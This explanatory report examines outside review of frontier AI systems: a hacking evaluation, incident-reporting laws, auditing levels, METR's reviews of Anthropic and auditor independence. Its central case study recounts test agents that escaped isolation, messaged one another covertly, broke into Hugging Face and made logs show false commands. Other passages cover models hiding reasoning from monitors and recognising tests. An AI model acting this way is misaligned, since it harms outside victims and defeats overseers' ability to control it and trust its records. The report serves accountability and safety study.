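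GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 of its runs. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs it finished, and an unrelated technical fault stopped a twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The reasoning behind the 3/*n* rule also works for successes, so 12 out of 12 gives 95% confidence that the model's true success rate on this network is above 78%.

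The institute disclosed much of what a reviewer would ask for. It tested GPT-6.2 Astra over four days in mid-November, shortly before the model's release, with the safeguards against hacking switched off. The results therefore show what the model can do, but not what a member of the public could get it to do. The test network had automated defences but no security staff watching for intruders. It was also smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users.

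The institute also disclosed that a configuration error gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than it had intended (Thesis9, *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?*, 2026). The models had no passwords, but they effectively began like an attacker who already has a foothold inside the company. The 12 successes are therefore good evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra can work its way through a well-defended network, but not that it can get into one from outside. The institute plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

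The institute says the results support OpenAI's "Critical" rating. That seems right, but the support is weaker than a perfect record suggests, because an "end-to-end" attack would normally include breaking in, and a "hardened" company would normally have someone watching the network. However, the institute calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling", since the models may be capable of more than this test could show.

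OpenAI had already given its model the highest risk rating available, so the outside test could only confirm that rating or suggest that it was too high. Regulators will more often want to check a reassuring rating, for which an outside test is less conclusive. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol's failures may not mean that it was unable to break into such a network. Thesis9 notes the institute's caveat that the model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

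## How can a reviewer tell whether an incident review found the causes?

An incident can reveal a danger that testers missed during the risk assessment. The developer then has to report the incident to the authorities, which may take an hour, and find out why it happened, which may take months. The American state laws regulate the reporting in some detail but require very little explanation of the cause.

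### What developers have to report

In Illinois, a developer has 72 hours to report a "critical safety incident" once it has good reason to believe one has occurred, or 24 hours if it discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The 72-hour report must contain the date, the reasons the event qualifies and "a short and plain statement" describing it. A developer that learns more later "may" amend its report. State officials must review the reports, but nobody has to investigate the causes. The reports are exempt from freedom of information requests, and the public gets only an annual summary of anonymised information, starting in 2029. California requires the same items within 15 days, and New York requires them within 72 hours.

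A short first report is sensible, because few developers could explain a complicated failure in three days. But these laws never require a fuller one, which is a weakness. Under the EU code of practice, developers send a first report within two to 15 days, depending on the harm, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. They commit to describing the chain of events and analysing the root causes, including any safeguards that failed.

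The Illinois definition also leaves out many serious failures. Three of its four categories require death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. It applies only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. A model could break into another company's computers without clearly fitting any of the four categories.

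### What a good review contains

Suppose a nurse injects a patient with concentrated potassium instead of saline because the two ampoules look alike. A poor review concludes that the nurse was careless and recommends more training. In a good review, the reviewers first secure the ampoules and records before anyone discards or edits them. They then reconstruct the shift hour by hour, including what people knew at each point, and compare the staff's memories with the records.

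They also look for causes beyond the nurse's mistake. They might find that the hospital had changed supplier, that the new ampoules looked like the old salt water ones, and that another nurse had reported a near miss in March. The hospital could then stop keeping concentrated potassium on the ward, which would protect patients even when a nurse is tired. Someone should check the cupboards some months later to confirm the change happened.

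Hospitals have long had to review their most serious incidents, usually through a procedure called root cause analysis, often with disappointing results. Safety specialists call a recommendation strong if it changes equipment or the workplace to make the error difficult or impossible, and weak if it relies on people remembering a rule. Hibbert and colleagues (2018) graded the recommendations from reviews in the Australian state of Victoria and rated only a small minority as strong. The most common recommendations were to revise policies and provide more training.

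*The problem with root cause analysis* (Peerally et al., 2017) gives several reasons why these reviews disappoint. The name "root cause analysis" encourages people to look for a single cause. Review teams often lack time, training and independence, and managers may influence what they write. Hospitals usually study each incident on its own, so they miss patterns. Some causes, such as the design of a drug's packaging, are also beyond any one hospital's control. A reviewer should therefore be suspicious of an AI incident review that names one cause, ignores similar events or recommends only changes that are easy for the developer to make.

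In aviation, investigators are separate from the organisations whose mistakes they might find. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board takes control of the wreckage and flight recorders after an airline crash and can compel people to give evidence. The airline and the manufacturer contribute expertise, but the board writes the conclusions. It doesn't regulate airlines, so it can also criticise the regulator. It publishes recommendations and tracks what happens to them, and its reports are not admissible in lawsuits for damages, which makes it somewhat easier for companies to cooperate.

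These investigations commonly take a year or more. That is tolerable for an aircraft that will fly for decades, but an AI developer may have replaced the model several times by then. Someone investigating an AI incident would probably need to publish urgent findings within weeks and leave the full explanation for later.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The best-documented AI incident so far happened in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model. OpenAI had deliberately switched off some safeguards for the test. The models ran as agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, and OpenAI intended to keep them isolated from each other and from the internet. But they found a way to exchange messages, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

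Hugging Face made the incident public before OpenAI knew that its models were responsible. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous AI system had gained access to some internal datasets and credentials, but that the company had found no evidence of tampering with public models. On 20 July, OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own tests when the two companies found they were looking at the same stolen credentials. OpenAI announced its role the next day.

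Executives at other AI companies soon wanted to know more, and OpenAI promised a thorough review with external advisers, overseen by its board's Safety and Security Committee (Fortune, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, 2026). On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report with a detailed timeline. Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* the same day (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They estimated that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

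### OpenAI's account of the causes

OpenAI attributes the agents' behaviour to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, models trained to be persistent, and misleading messages from other agents. Its evidence about the tasks is fairly strong. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one ((0.93 ÷ 0.22) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 0.78)). This doesn't prove that impossibility alone was responsible, because hard tasks take longer, and agents that worked longer were more likely to find the message board.

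OpenAI examined the models' training as well as the test, and found cases in which a model had been rewarded for cheating or for probing systems it was not supposed to touch. In one training run that contributed to the research model, such probing became more common as training went on. This is a much better explanation than "the model misbehaved" because it identifies something OpenAI can change. But it also makes the events seem less like the result of a rare combination of circumstances, since training had been encouraging this behaviour.

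The timeline gives another reason to doubt the word "unexpected". OpenAI had several warnings before the attack:

| Date | What people at OpenAI noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | A team saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission | Agents were still exchanging messages in June |
| 27 June | An alert led responders to a hacking test in which agents were using an internal service as a message board | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
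| 5 July | Agents had taken administrator-level control of that service | OpenAI rebuilt it with new restrictions and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 8–13 July | No alert that led to action | Agents got back onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual activity inside OpenAI | OpenAI stopped the test and found the connection the next day |

The decision on 27 June to let the test continue needs the most explanation, because an alarm had worked and responders had understood much of what they were seeing. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response" and that the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the significance of the message board in early July. It doesn't explain why. The on-call staff may not have known about the events in May, may have had no rule for this kind of case, or may have been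 reluctant to interrupt an important test. Each possibility calls for a different remedy. OpenAI says it is still reviewing how it responds to such incidents.

### Would the remedies work?

OpenAI's strongest remedies, by the standard used for hospital recommendations, are its changes to the test environment, because these can work even if nobody is watching. The company now bars high-risk tests from the internet, apart from a controlled service that some workflows need, and puts two separate layers of network controls around those tests.

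A new rule for alerts relies more on people. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. The rule would have applied on 27 June, when the alert was genuine. The weakest remedies are those OpenAI was still developing, including a framework for deciding which kinds of behaviour staff must escalate.

OpenAI also reports that its new monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI built the system after studying this attack, so a different attack would be a harder test. Better detection wouldn't have helped much in June, when staff received an alert and carried on. To find out whether the remedies work, someone could secretly stage a similar breach in a closed test environment and measure how long staff take to stop it.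 This is similar to planting faults for red-teamers to find.

In early experiments, OpenAI found that agents were over a hundred times less likely to attack outside systems when they had the instructions and software used in its public products. This supports its claim that the test conditions contributed to the attack. But developers have to switch off some protections to measure what a model can do, so the barriers around the test must work without those protections.

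### What the outside investigators could check

Wijk and colleagues show how a reviewer can test whether evidence is complete. They picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and searched about 1,300 transcripts for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the message board. But most of the transcripts had small gaps, and the method could not detect agents that communicated only through other channels.

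The investigators also had to consider whether the agents had falsified the evidence. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had made the record show one command while the system ran another. All the examples they noticed were small, obvious trials, but subtler ones would have been harder to find. OpenAI says that none of the manipulation it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. The two findings may concern different logs. A reviewer should ask OpenAI to reconcile them, because every later conclusion depends on the records.

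The investigators had a large volume of text to cover in six days, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although agents running on that model had taken part in the attack. They found that it made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about. A comment on the forum version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* quotes one example, in which the model described a disguised change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that it was malicious. The investigators saw no sign that the model was deliberately lying but could not rule it out. An unrelated model might have been safer, especially for checking a sample of the findings.

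OpenAI had agreed to seven questions about what the agents did and why, but these did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a broader pattern, how well the safeguards worked or whether OpenAI's remedies were adequate. The investigators could not run the research model, which accounted for about 95% of the agents involved, and OpenAI redacted some details of how it had trained and used that model. Their report is therefore good evidence of what the agents did that week, but it is not enough to confirm most of OpenAI's explanation.

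Running the model again would have allowed a test that air-crash investigators can't do, since they can't repeat a flight with the same crew and one thing changed. An AI investigator could run the same agents in a sealed environment, with and without the impossible tasks, and compare how often they try to break out.

### What other people found

More evidence appeared after the two reports. In a letter to OpenAI on 9 September, Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) cited researchers who had found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website, apparently from OpenAI's agents, which had used it to communicate for weeks. The researchers suggested that OpenAI had learned of this by June and cut off the agents' access. Blumenthal also cited a New York Times report of 3 September that OpenAI had dictated the terms of the outside investigation and limited it to one week of data.

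A week later, The News International's *OpenAI autonomous agents probed Hugging Face for vulnerabilities weeks before major breach* (2026) described independent findings that agents had taken over two Hugging Face accounts and used them to send malformed files to the company's servers. OpenAI had already reported that agents used exposed Hugging Face credentials in May, but it found no evidence of a connection with the July break-in. The two events may share a cause even if they were technically separate, and a review that covers only one attack could miss it. Peerally and colleagues found this fault, among others, in hospitals.

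Several important questions therefore remained after OpenAI published its report:

- Why did staff let the test continue on 27 June, and who decided to resume testing on 7 July?
- How many similar incidents had there been? Blumenthal quotes an OpenAI employee, from *Time* magazine, as saying that "related incidents have been happening for a while".
- When did OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee learn of the breaches, and did the company reject any of its recommendations?
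- Why did OpenAI exclude its agents' attacks on its own systems from the outside investigation? Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) lists this among the questions that commentators raised.

### Who asked for an independent inquiry

Blumenthal used the incident to argue for mandatory independent audits. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) reports that on 10 September, Senator Josh Hawley opened his own investigation and Senator Chris Van Hollen asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they needed to assess its models. OpenAI replied that it had already investigated extensively and published a detailed report.

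METR wants outside researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with permission to run the models and analyse the training data. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* also reports that METR has documented 44 cases in which leading developers' agents did things their users had not wanted, escaped from a test environment or fabricated results. Comparing those cases would help an investigator judge whether the events at OpenAI were a rare confluence.

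In November, members of Congress from both parties proposed a permanent board to review cyber and AI incidents (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*). A similar US board, the Cyber Safety Review Board, made up of officials and industry experts, examined a break-in at Microsoft in 2024. Microsoft had published an explanation of how the intruders obtained a crucial digital key without firm evidence for it, and corrected it only after the board asked about it repeatedly. The government dismissed the board's members in January 2025.

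## What access and independence does a reviewer need?

A reviewer needs enough access to find the faults in a developer's work and enough independence to report them. Developers still control much of both. When skilled outsiders investigated the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI set the terms. The investigators had six days and seven agreed questions, and they could not run the model behind most of the agents.

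### Four levels of assurance

Two reviewers can both write "we found no serious problems" after very different amounts of work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to help readers tell such statements apart. Each level is a stated degree of confidence in a review's conclusions, which depends on how much the reviewer could see and test.

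| Level | Duration | What the reviewer sees | What the reviewer takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents and interviews | Most of what the company says about its training and practices |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some internal workings of the main systems; sample logs; the full safety case; release decisions; staff from several departments | That the samples are typical and the company isn't actively deceiving anyone |
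| AAL-3, high | Several years | The full internals of every model; training data; computing records; any decision or relevant employee | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident records from the hardware and inspections at short notice | That nobody has invented a completely new way to cheat |

Suppose the hypothetical developer with the 200 laboratory questions hired a reviewer at each level. The AAL-1 reviewer would run some biology tests with the filters off and might get a worrying score, but would learn little about how the developer got its reassuring one. The AAL-2 reviewer would rerun some of the 200 questions, notice the refusals and read the release committee's minutes. If the developer had an undisclosed, more dangerous model that only its own staff used, the AAL-2 reviewer would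 probably miss it. The AAL-3 reviewer should notice that some computing power was unaccounted for.

Brundage and colleagues write that AAL-1 cannot detect gaps between a company's documents and its practice. A developer that promises to consult outside biologists but never does could therefore pass a review at this level.

They also warn that a reviewer can assess one system correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion about the company. The public version of a model may be well protected while employees use another version with far more permissions, or the company may loosen a filter a week after the review. They recommend that reviewers state the conditions under which their findings hold, and that the findings lapse when those conditions change.

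Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for advanced AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. In January 2026, they expected AAL-2 to become possible by mid-year. They considered AAL-3 at least very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible, because much of the necessary technology was not ready. To rule out a large undisclosed training run, an AAL-3 reviewer has to account for how the developer used its computing power, which is technically hard. An AAL-4 reviewer also needs chips that can provide proof of what they have run and logs that nobody can secretly alter. Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute have tried out secure hardware that protects both the developer's model and the reviewer's tests, but only on small systems not in real use.

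Developers would also have to let auditors examine any decision for years, and none has agreed to do so. Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if large investments began soon, but they marked both dates as uncertain. Some of them work for organisations that assess AI systems, such as METR and Apollo Research, so they have a professional interest in this kind of work.

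### What METR learned from private evidence

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) shows what a reviewer can learn from non-public material. Anthropic had argued that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe through sabotage, for example by secretly weakening safety research or leaving a back door in code. It considered nine ways this could happen and relied on three general claims: that Opus 4 was unreliable at very complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning during them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

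Over about ten weeks, METR read the unredacted report, an internal critique by another Anthropic team, samples of test data, and the evidence behind Anthropic's earlier decision that Opus 4 had not crossed an autonomy threshold. METR also made a checklist of the assumptions its judgment would depend on and asked Anthropic to confirm or deny each one.

One assumption concerned the model's chain of thought, the text it writes while working through a problem. Monitors can read this text for signs of bad intentions. But if a model is penalized in training for writing suspicious thoughts, it may learn to leave them out while behaving just as badly. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure of this kind on Opus 4. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.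 An outsider with only the public report could hardly have caught this mistake, and Anthropic itself seems to have discovered it only because METR asked.

METR agreed that the risk was very low, overall and for each of the nine routes, but disagreed with parts of the reasoning. It argued that Opus 4 might have bad goals or recognise a test without writing about either, which would make Anthropic's tests of its behaviour less informative than the company claimed. Anthropic had also not explained how it judged the difficulty of sabotaging safety research or poisoning the training data of future models. METR did not think any of these problems overturned the conclusion. An earlier draft of its review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues. The final version listed 3 and 9, mainly because Anthropic had fixed many of the others.

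The review also had limits. METR wanted to question employees who had not seen Anthropic's answers to the checklist, to compare their accounts with the company's. Anthropic asked for volunteers, but METR had interviewed only one person by publication. METR also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of the computing power used for each model, and it could not publish the checklist answers. Anthropic had the right to check the review for confidential information before publication but changed nothing.

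This review would fall between AAL-1 and AAL-2 on the scale that Brundage and colleagues later proposed. METR read the kind of internal documents that AAL-2 requires but did not rerun Anthropic's tests. A developer that set out to deceive METR might well have succeeded.

### Deeper access and heavier redaction

In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions and showed METR five passages it had removed from the public version. METR found several of the report's supporting claims weak. It also noted minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment assessment had missed, and suspected that the model's awareness of being tested had weakened the results.

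METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but said it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident. In its May review of Anthropic's evidence on automated research, METR rejected the company's staff survey but accepted its conclusion, also relying partly on what had happened since the release. A reviewer who must decide before release will not have this kind of evidence.

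METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) came from a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, none of which could veto its publication. METR called this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements, although it had not designed the pilot to provide "robust accountability".

METR then spent 11 weeks, from August to October, studying how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team interviewed about 15 employees and examined data on computing power, staffing and unreleased models. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks.

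Anthropic's private evidence differed from its public account. In a document published in August, Anthropic stated that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

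According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. Readers can therefore check less of this assessment than of the 2025 review, when Anthropic's redactions were small and METR considered them reasonable. METR was allowed to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. That helps, but much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and outsiders cannot judge whether METR chose the right one. The more evidence a reviewer sees but can't publish, the more readers have to rely on the reviewer's competence and independence.

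### Reviewers inside the company

In September 2026, GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* proposed placing evaluators inside AI companies, with access to systems, staff and documents similar to an employee's. So far, most outside evaluators have tested models through an external interface before release. They cannot see how developers use the models internally, and OpenAI's agents first escaped control during internal use.

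GovAI recommends that developers start now with embedded evaluators in three areas: how developers monitor the AI agents working inside the company, which permissions and security controls those agents have, and how well aligned the models are. The evaluators would work continuously, publish detailed reports at least every quarter, and have a clear procedure for escalating urgent concerns. An embedded evaluator at OpenAI might have seen the alert of 27 June and asked why the test was continuing. That would have achieved little unless the evaluator could reach someone with the power to stop the test, such as a board committee or a regulator.

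Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reports that the company had begun giving a METR team employee-like access by mid-October. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. By that standard, anyone who relies on Accenture's findings should ask what other business it does with Anthropic.

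People who share an office for months may also become reluctant to criticise one another. A report that the Federal Reserve Bank of New York commissioned in 2009 found that its bank examiners had often been too deferential to the banks they supervised. Factory audit teams reported slightly fewer violations when a member had been to the factory before. The organisation that supplies embedded evaluators could rotate them and have colleagues who never visit the company read their drafts. But each newcomer needs weeks to learn how the company works.

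### Whether developers act on the findings

A reviewer with excellent access achieves little if the developer ignores the findings. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a November 2026 study from Harvard's Belfer Center, tried to measure how often this happens. It collected 1,120 findings from 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026. It classified 211 as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible hazard under developers' own safety frameworks, and 179 of those met its criteria for significant risk.

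They found no specific and proportionate public response from the company for 154 of the 179 findings (86%). A response counted only if it was a concrete measure, such as a changed model, a new safeguard or restricted access, and the company explicitly linked it to the finding. Policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

The 86% figure may include serious findings that developers acted on, because a company that fixed a weakness quietly, or without crediting the evaluator, would count as not having responded. Some developers may also have good security reasons for keeping quiet about a fix. But if most of these findings did lead to repairs, the public can't tell, and neither can a reviewer who wants to check whether the repairs worked.

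Regulators could deal with this by requiring developers to reply in writing to every serious finding, saying what they changed or why they changed nothing. The reply could go to the regulator in confidence if publishing it would help attackers. The Belfer researchers similarly recommend formal processes for responding to findings, fixing problems and following up, based on other regulated industries. Stephen Casper, one of the four Belfer researchers, also co-wrote GovAI's proposal and *Frontier AI Auditing*, so the three works are not fully independent arguments for stronger outside review.

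### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on who should choose and pay a reviewer comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan described it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Gujarat required certain industrial plants to have an outside auditor measure their pollution every year and send the results to the regulator. Each plant chose its own auditor and negotiated the fee, so an auditor who reported high pollution could expect to lose the client.

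The researchers worked with the regulator for two years and included 473 plants. About half, chosen at random, continued under the old system. For the other half, the researchers changed several things together:

- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central fund, so a plant could not withhold it.
- They sent independent engineers to backcheck (repeat) a random sample of the auditors' measurements.
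- In the second year, they paid auditors more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates (fine dust and soot), while the backchecks found that 59% did. Suspiciously many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met a limit. Audit firms that worked under both systems reported more truthfully under the new one, so a lack of skill cannot explain the false readings.

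Plants under the new system also reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, a modest amount compared with the differences between plants, and the worst polluters made the largest cuts. Most research on auditing shows at best that auditors found more faults, whereas here the more truthful reports led to less of the harm that the law was supposed to prevent.

The experiment has two main limitations. First, the researchers introduced the changes together, so they could not tell how much each one contributed. A government that adopted only random assignment might get a much smaller effect. Second, the auditors were measuring something physical, so an engineer with the right instrument could show that a reading was false.

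AI reviewers have only partly escaped the arrangement that failed in Gujarat:

| | Old system in Gujarat | Experimental system | METR's reviews of Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the reviewer? | The plant | Chance | Anthropic decides whom to admit |
| Who pays? | The plant | A central fund | No fee from Anthropic |
| Who repeats the measurements? | Usually nobody | Independent engineers | No designated second reviewer |

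METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR accepts no compensation for this work, although OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access to models and free usage. Refusing payment removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but METR still needs developers' permission to do these reviews, so it has some reason to soften its criticism in one review to keep access for the next. METR's criticisms of Anthropic suggest that this pressure has not stopped it from criticizing developers, but they don't show how it would respond if a developer threatened to withdraw access over a damaging finding.

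A regulator could adapt the Gujarat system to AI without much difficulty. Developers would pay a levy into a public fund, and the regulator would use it to hire reviewers and assign them. Random assignment works poorly when only two or three organisations can do the job, but even then the regulator, rather than the developer, could choose the reviewer. A second team could repeat a sample of the tests. If it repeated one test in five, it would have an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of checking at least one result from a reviewer who had falsified ten.

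Backchecks would work less well for judgments. A second team can check whether a model scored 41% on a set of questions. But if two reviewers disagree about whether that score makes the model safe to release, both may be honest, and no measurement can settle the disagreement. Paying and assigning reviewers centrally would still help, because it removes a reason to resolve every doubt in the developer's favour.

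### Who may call themselves an AI auditor?

American policymakers have started to decide who may review AI developers, but most of the rules don't exist yet. Illinois's SB 315 requires the annual auditor to be independent and sets rules for the auditor's access and for keeping and publishing the results, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI*. The act invokes accounting's generally accepted auditing standards, which require auditors to be competent and avoid conflicts of interest but don't specify what an auditor must know to judge a test of whether a model can help build a biological weapon. Bramwell (2026) objects in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that the act describes a profession that doesn't exist.

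California has passed two laws that could help create one. SB 813 asks a state agency to convene working groups that will set standards and procedures for "independent verification organizations", the name several states use for outside AI reviewers. AB 1405 sets up a public registry and bars anyone not on it from offering or conducting AI audits. A registry makes it easier to identify and exclude a dishonest auditor, but listing is little evidence of competence unless the standards are demanding. In Virginia, HB 797 only directs a legislative commission to study licensing and recommend a law, which legislators could consider in early 2027. The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, helped with the Illinois bill and testified on the California ones, so it is not a neutral judge of them.

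Licensing reviewers would not be enough by itself. Gujarat already certified its pollution auditors and limited how many years in a row they could audit the same plant, yet the auditors misreported on a large scale. A licence can show that reviewers know how to do the work, but they also need a reason to report bad news.

The White House Accord has the largest gap. Its signatories have promised to hire external auditors by the end of 2026, but it does not define who qualifies, what independence requires or how auditors should handle conflicts of interest (Desai, 2026, *Schellman CEO*). Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with reviews of very different quality. An auditing firm might even assess controls it had helped design. Desai recommends minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships and independent checks on the auditors' work.

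Desai runs Schellman, the firm that certified Oracle's AI management system, and Schellman sells the kind of accredited AI review that the article recommends. Stricter entry requirements could bring it business and keep out competitors. The article's criticism of the accord is still correct, as anyone can confirm by reading the accord. Its recommendation of accredited review deserves more suspicion, because accredited certifiers have approved management systems at companies whose products turned out to be dangerous.

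Someone also has to check the reviewers. Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB, which inspects the files of American financial auditors. The non-profit could withdraw accreditation from poor auditors, and a government would give final approval to its standards. The PCAOB's record suggests that such a body should read individual reviews in detail as well as check whether each firm has good procedures. The SEC recently replaced most of the PCAOB's board and cut its budget, which shows the danger of political control. A new body would be safer if its directors had fixed terms and its income came from a levy set in law.

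### Objections to outside review

One practical objection is that too few people can do this work. Many people who know how to test advanced models work for the developers, and independence rules make the shortage worse. Brundage and colleagues want waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors, in either direction. A strict rule could exclude many of the qualified people, but a lax one would let someone review their former team's work.

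The shortage is less serious than it first appears because only a handful of companies train the most capable models. Not every reviewer needs to be an expert on AI, either. Accountants can compare invoices with reported testing hours, security specialists can examine how a company protects its test environments, and biologists can judge whether test questions resemble real laboratory problems. Such a team would need relatively few people who understand the models' internal workings. A sensible compromise on waiting periods would be to bar people from reviewing their former employer for some years but let them review its competitors, with protection for the competitors' secrets.

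Developers also object that outsiders could leak valuable information or have it stolen. This concern is realistic, since METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents from that year. In March, attackers stole a key to public AI models and used it heavily. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes nobody accessed sensitive information, but it treated both as near misses and increased its spending on security.

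Reviewers can reduce this risk by working on the developer's premises and computers, so that nothing sensitive leaves the building. GovAI lists this as an advantage of embedded assessments. However, a developer that owns the computers may be able to watch the reviewer's tests and prepare for the next ones. Brundage and colleagues therefore want test environments that the developer cannot observe or influence. They also want auditors to assume that withheld evidence is unfavorable when a developer refuses access without a good reason. Under such a rule, the auditors of Facebook and TikTok could not have simply given no opinion when evidence was missing.

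Others worry that weak outside review could be worse than none. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system may do more to protect AI companies than people. The owners of the garment factory in Karachi, for example, used their certificate in their defence after the fire. If a law gave developers immunity for passing an audit, they would have a strong incentive to seek a lenient auditor. Legislators can avoid much of this danger by requiring audits without treating a favourable opinion as proof that the developer was careful.

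Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR staff members who investigated the Hugging Face break-in, considers auditing a valuable role but worries in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control, and developers rarely make claims precise enough to verify. An official auditor could therefore present a personal judgment as if it were the result of an established procedure.

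This is a good argument for making reviewers state exactly what they checked and how confident they are, but a weaker one for postponing review, because METR's question about training pressure didn't require settled science. Anthropic had made a factual statement, and looking into it changed the answer. Cotra also argues that researchers can't develop good safety standards while the evidence about risk stays hidden. On that view, the heavy redactions in METR's latest assessment both make that review hard to check and keep other researchers from learning how to do the next one better.

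## What does quality review cost, and where should the effort go?

Reviewers with the skill and access to find faults cost money, and there are too few of them to examine everything. No developer, evaluator or regulator seems to have published the price of an outside review of an advanced AI model, or the hours its staff spent on one. Some of METR's reviews of Anthropic took ten or eleven weeks, but it is hard to estimate their cost without knowing how many people worked on them. The best guide to the cost is what other fields pay for their reviews.

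### Doing the assessment and reviewing it

People often quote a single figure that combines the cost of doing an assessment with the cost of reviewing it. For example, after a government presentation in 2015, some people concluded that getting a new reactor design through review by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) cost $800 million. NRC's *Counting the Costs on Advanced Reactor Reviews* (2015) explains that most of that sum was the designer's spending on developing and testing the reactor, not payments to the NRC.

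NuScale, an American company that designs small nuclear reactors, spent more than $500 million and 2 million hours of work compiling the information for its first application, according to Canary Media's *A small modular nuclear reactor just got US approval*. NuScale forecast that the NRC's review would cost $55–65 million, on top of $12 million in fees for earlier discussions, according to slides from the industry's lobby group, NEI (2018). If that forecast was right, reviewing the design cost about a seventh as much as preparing the application.

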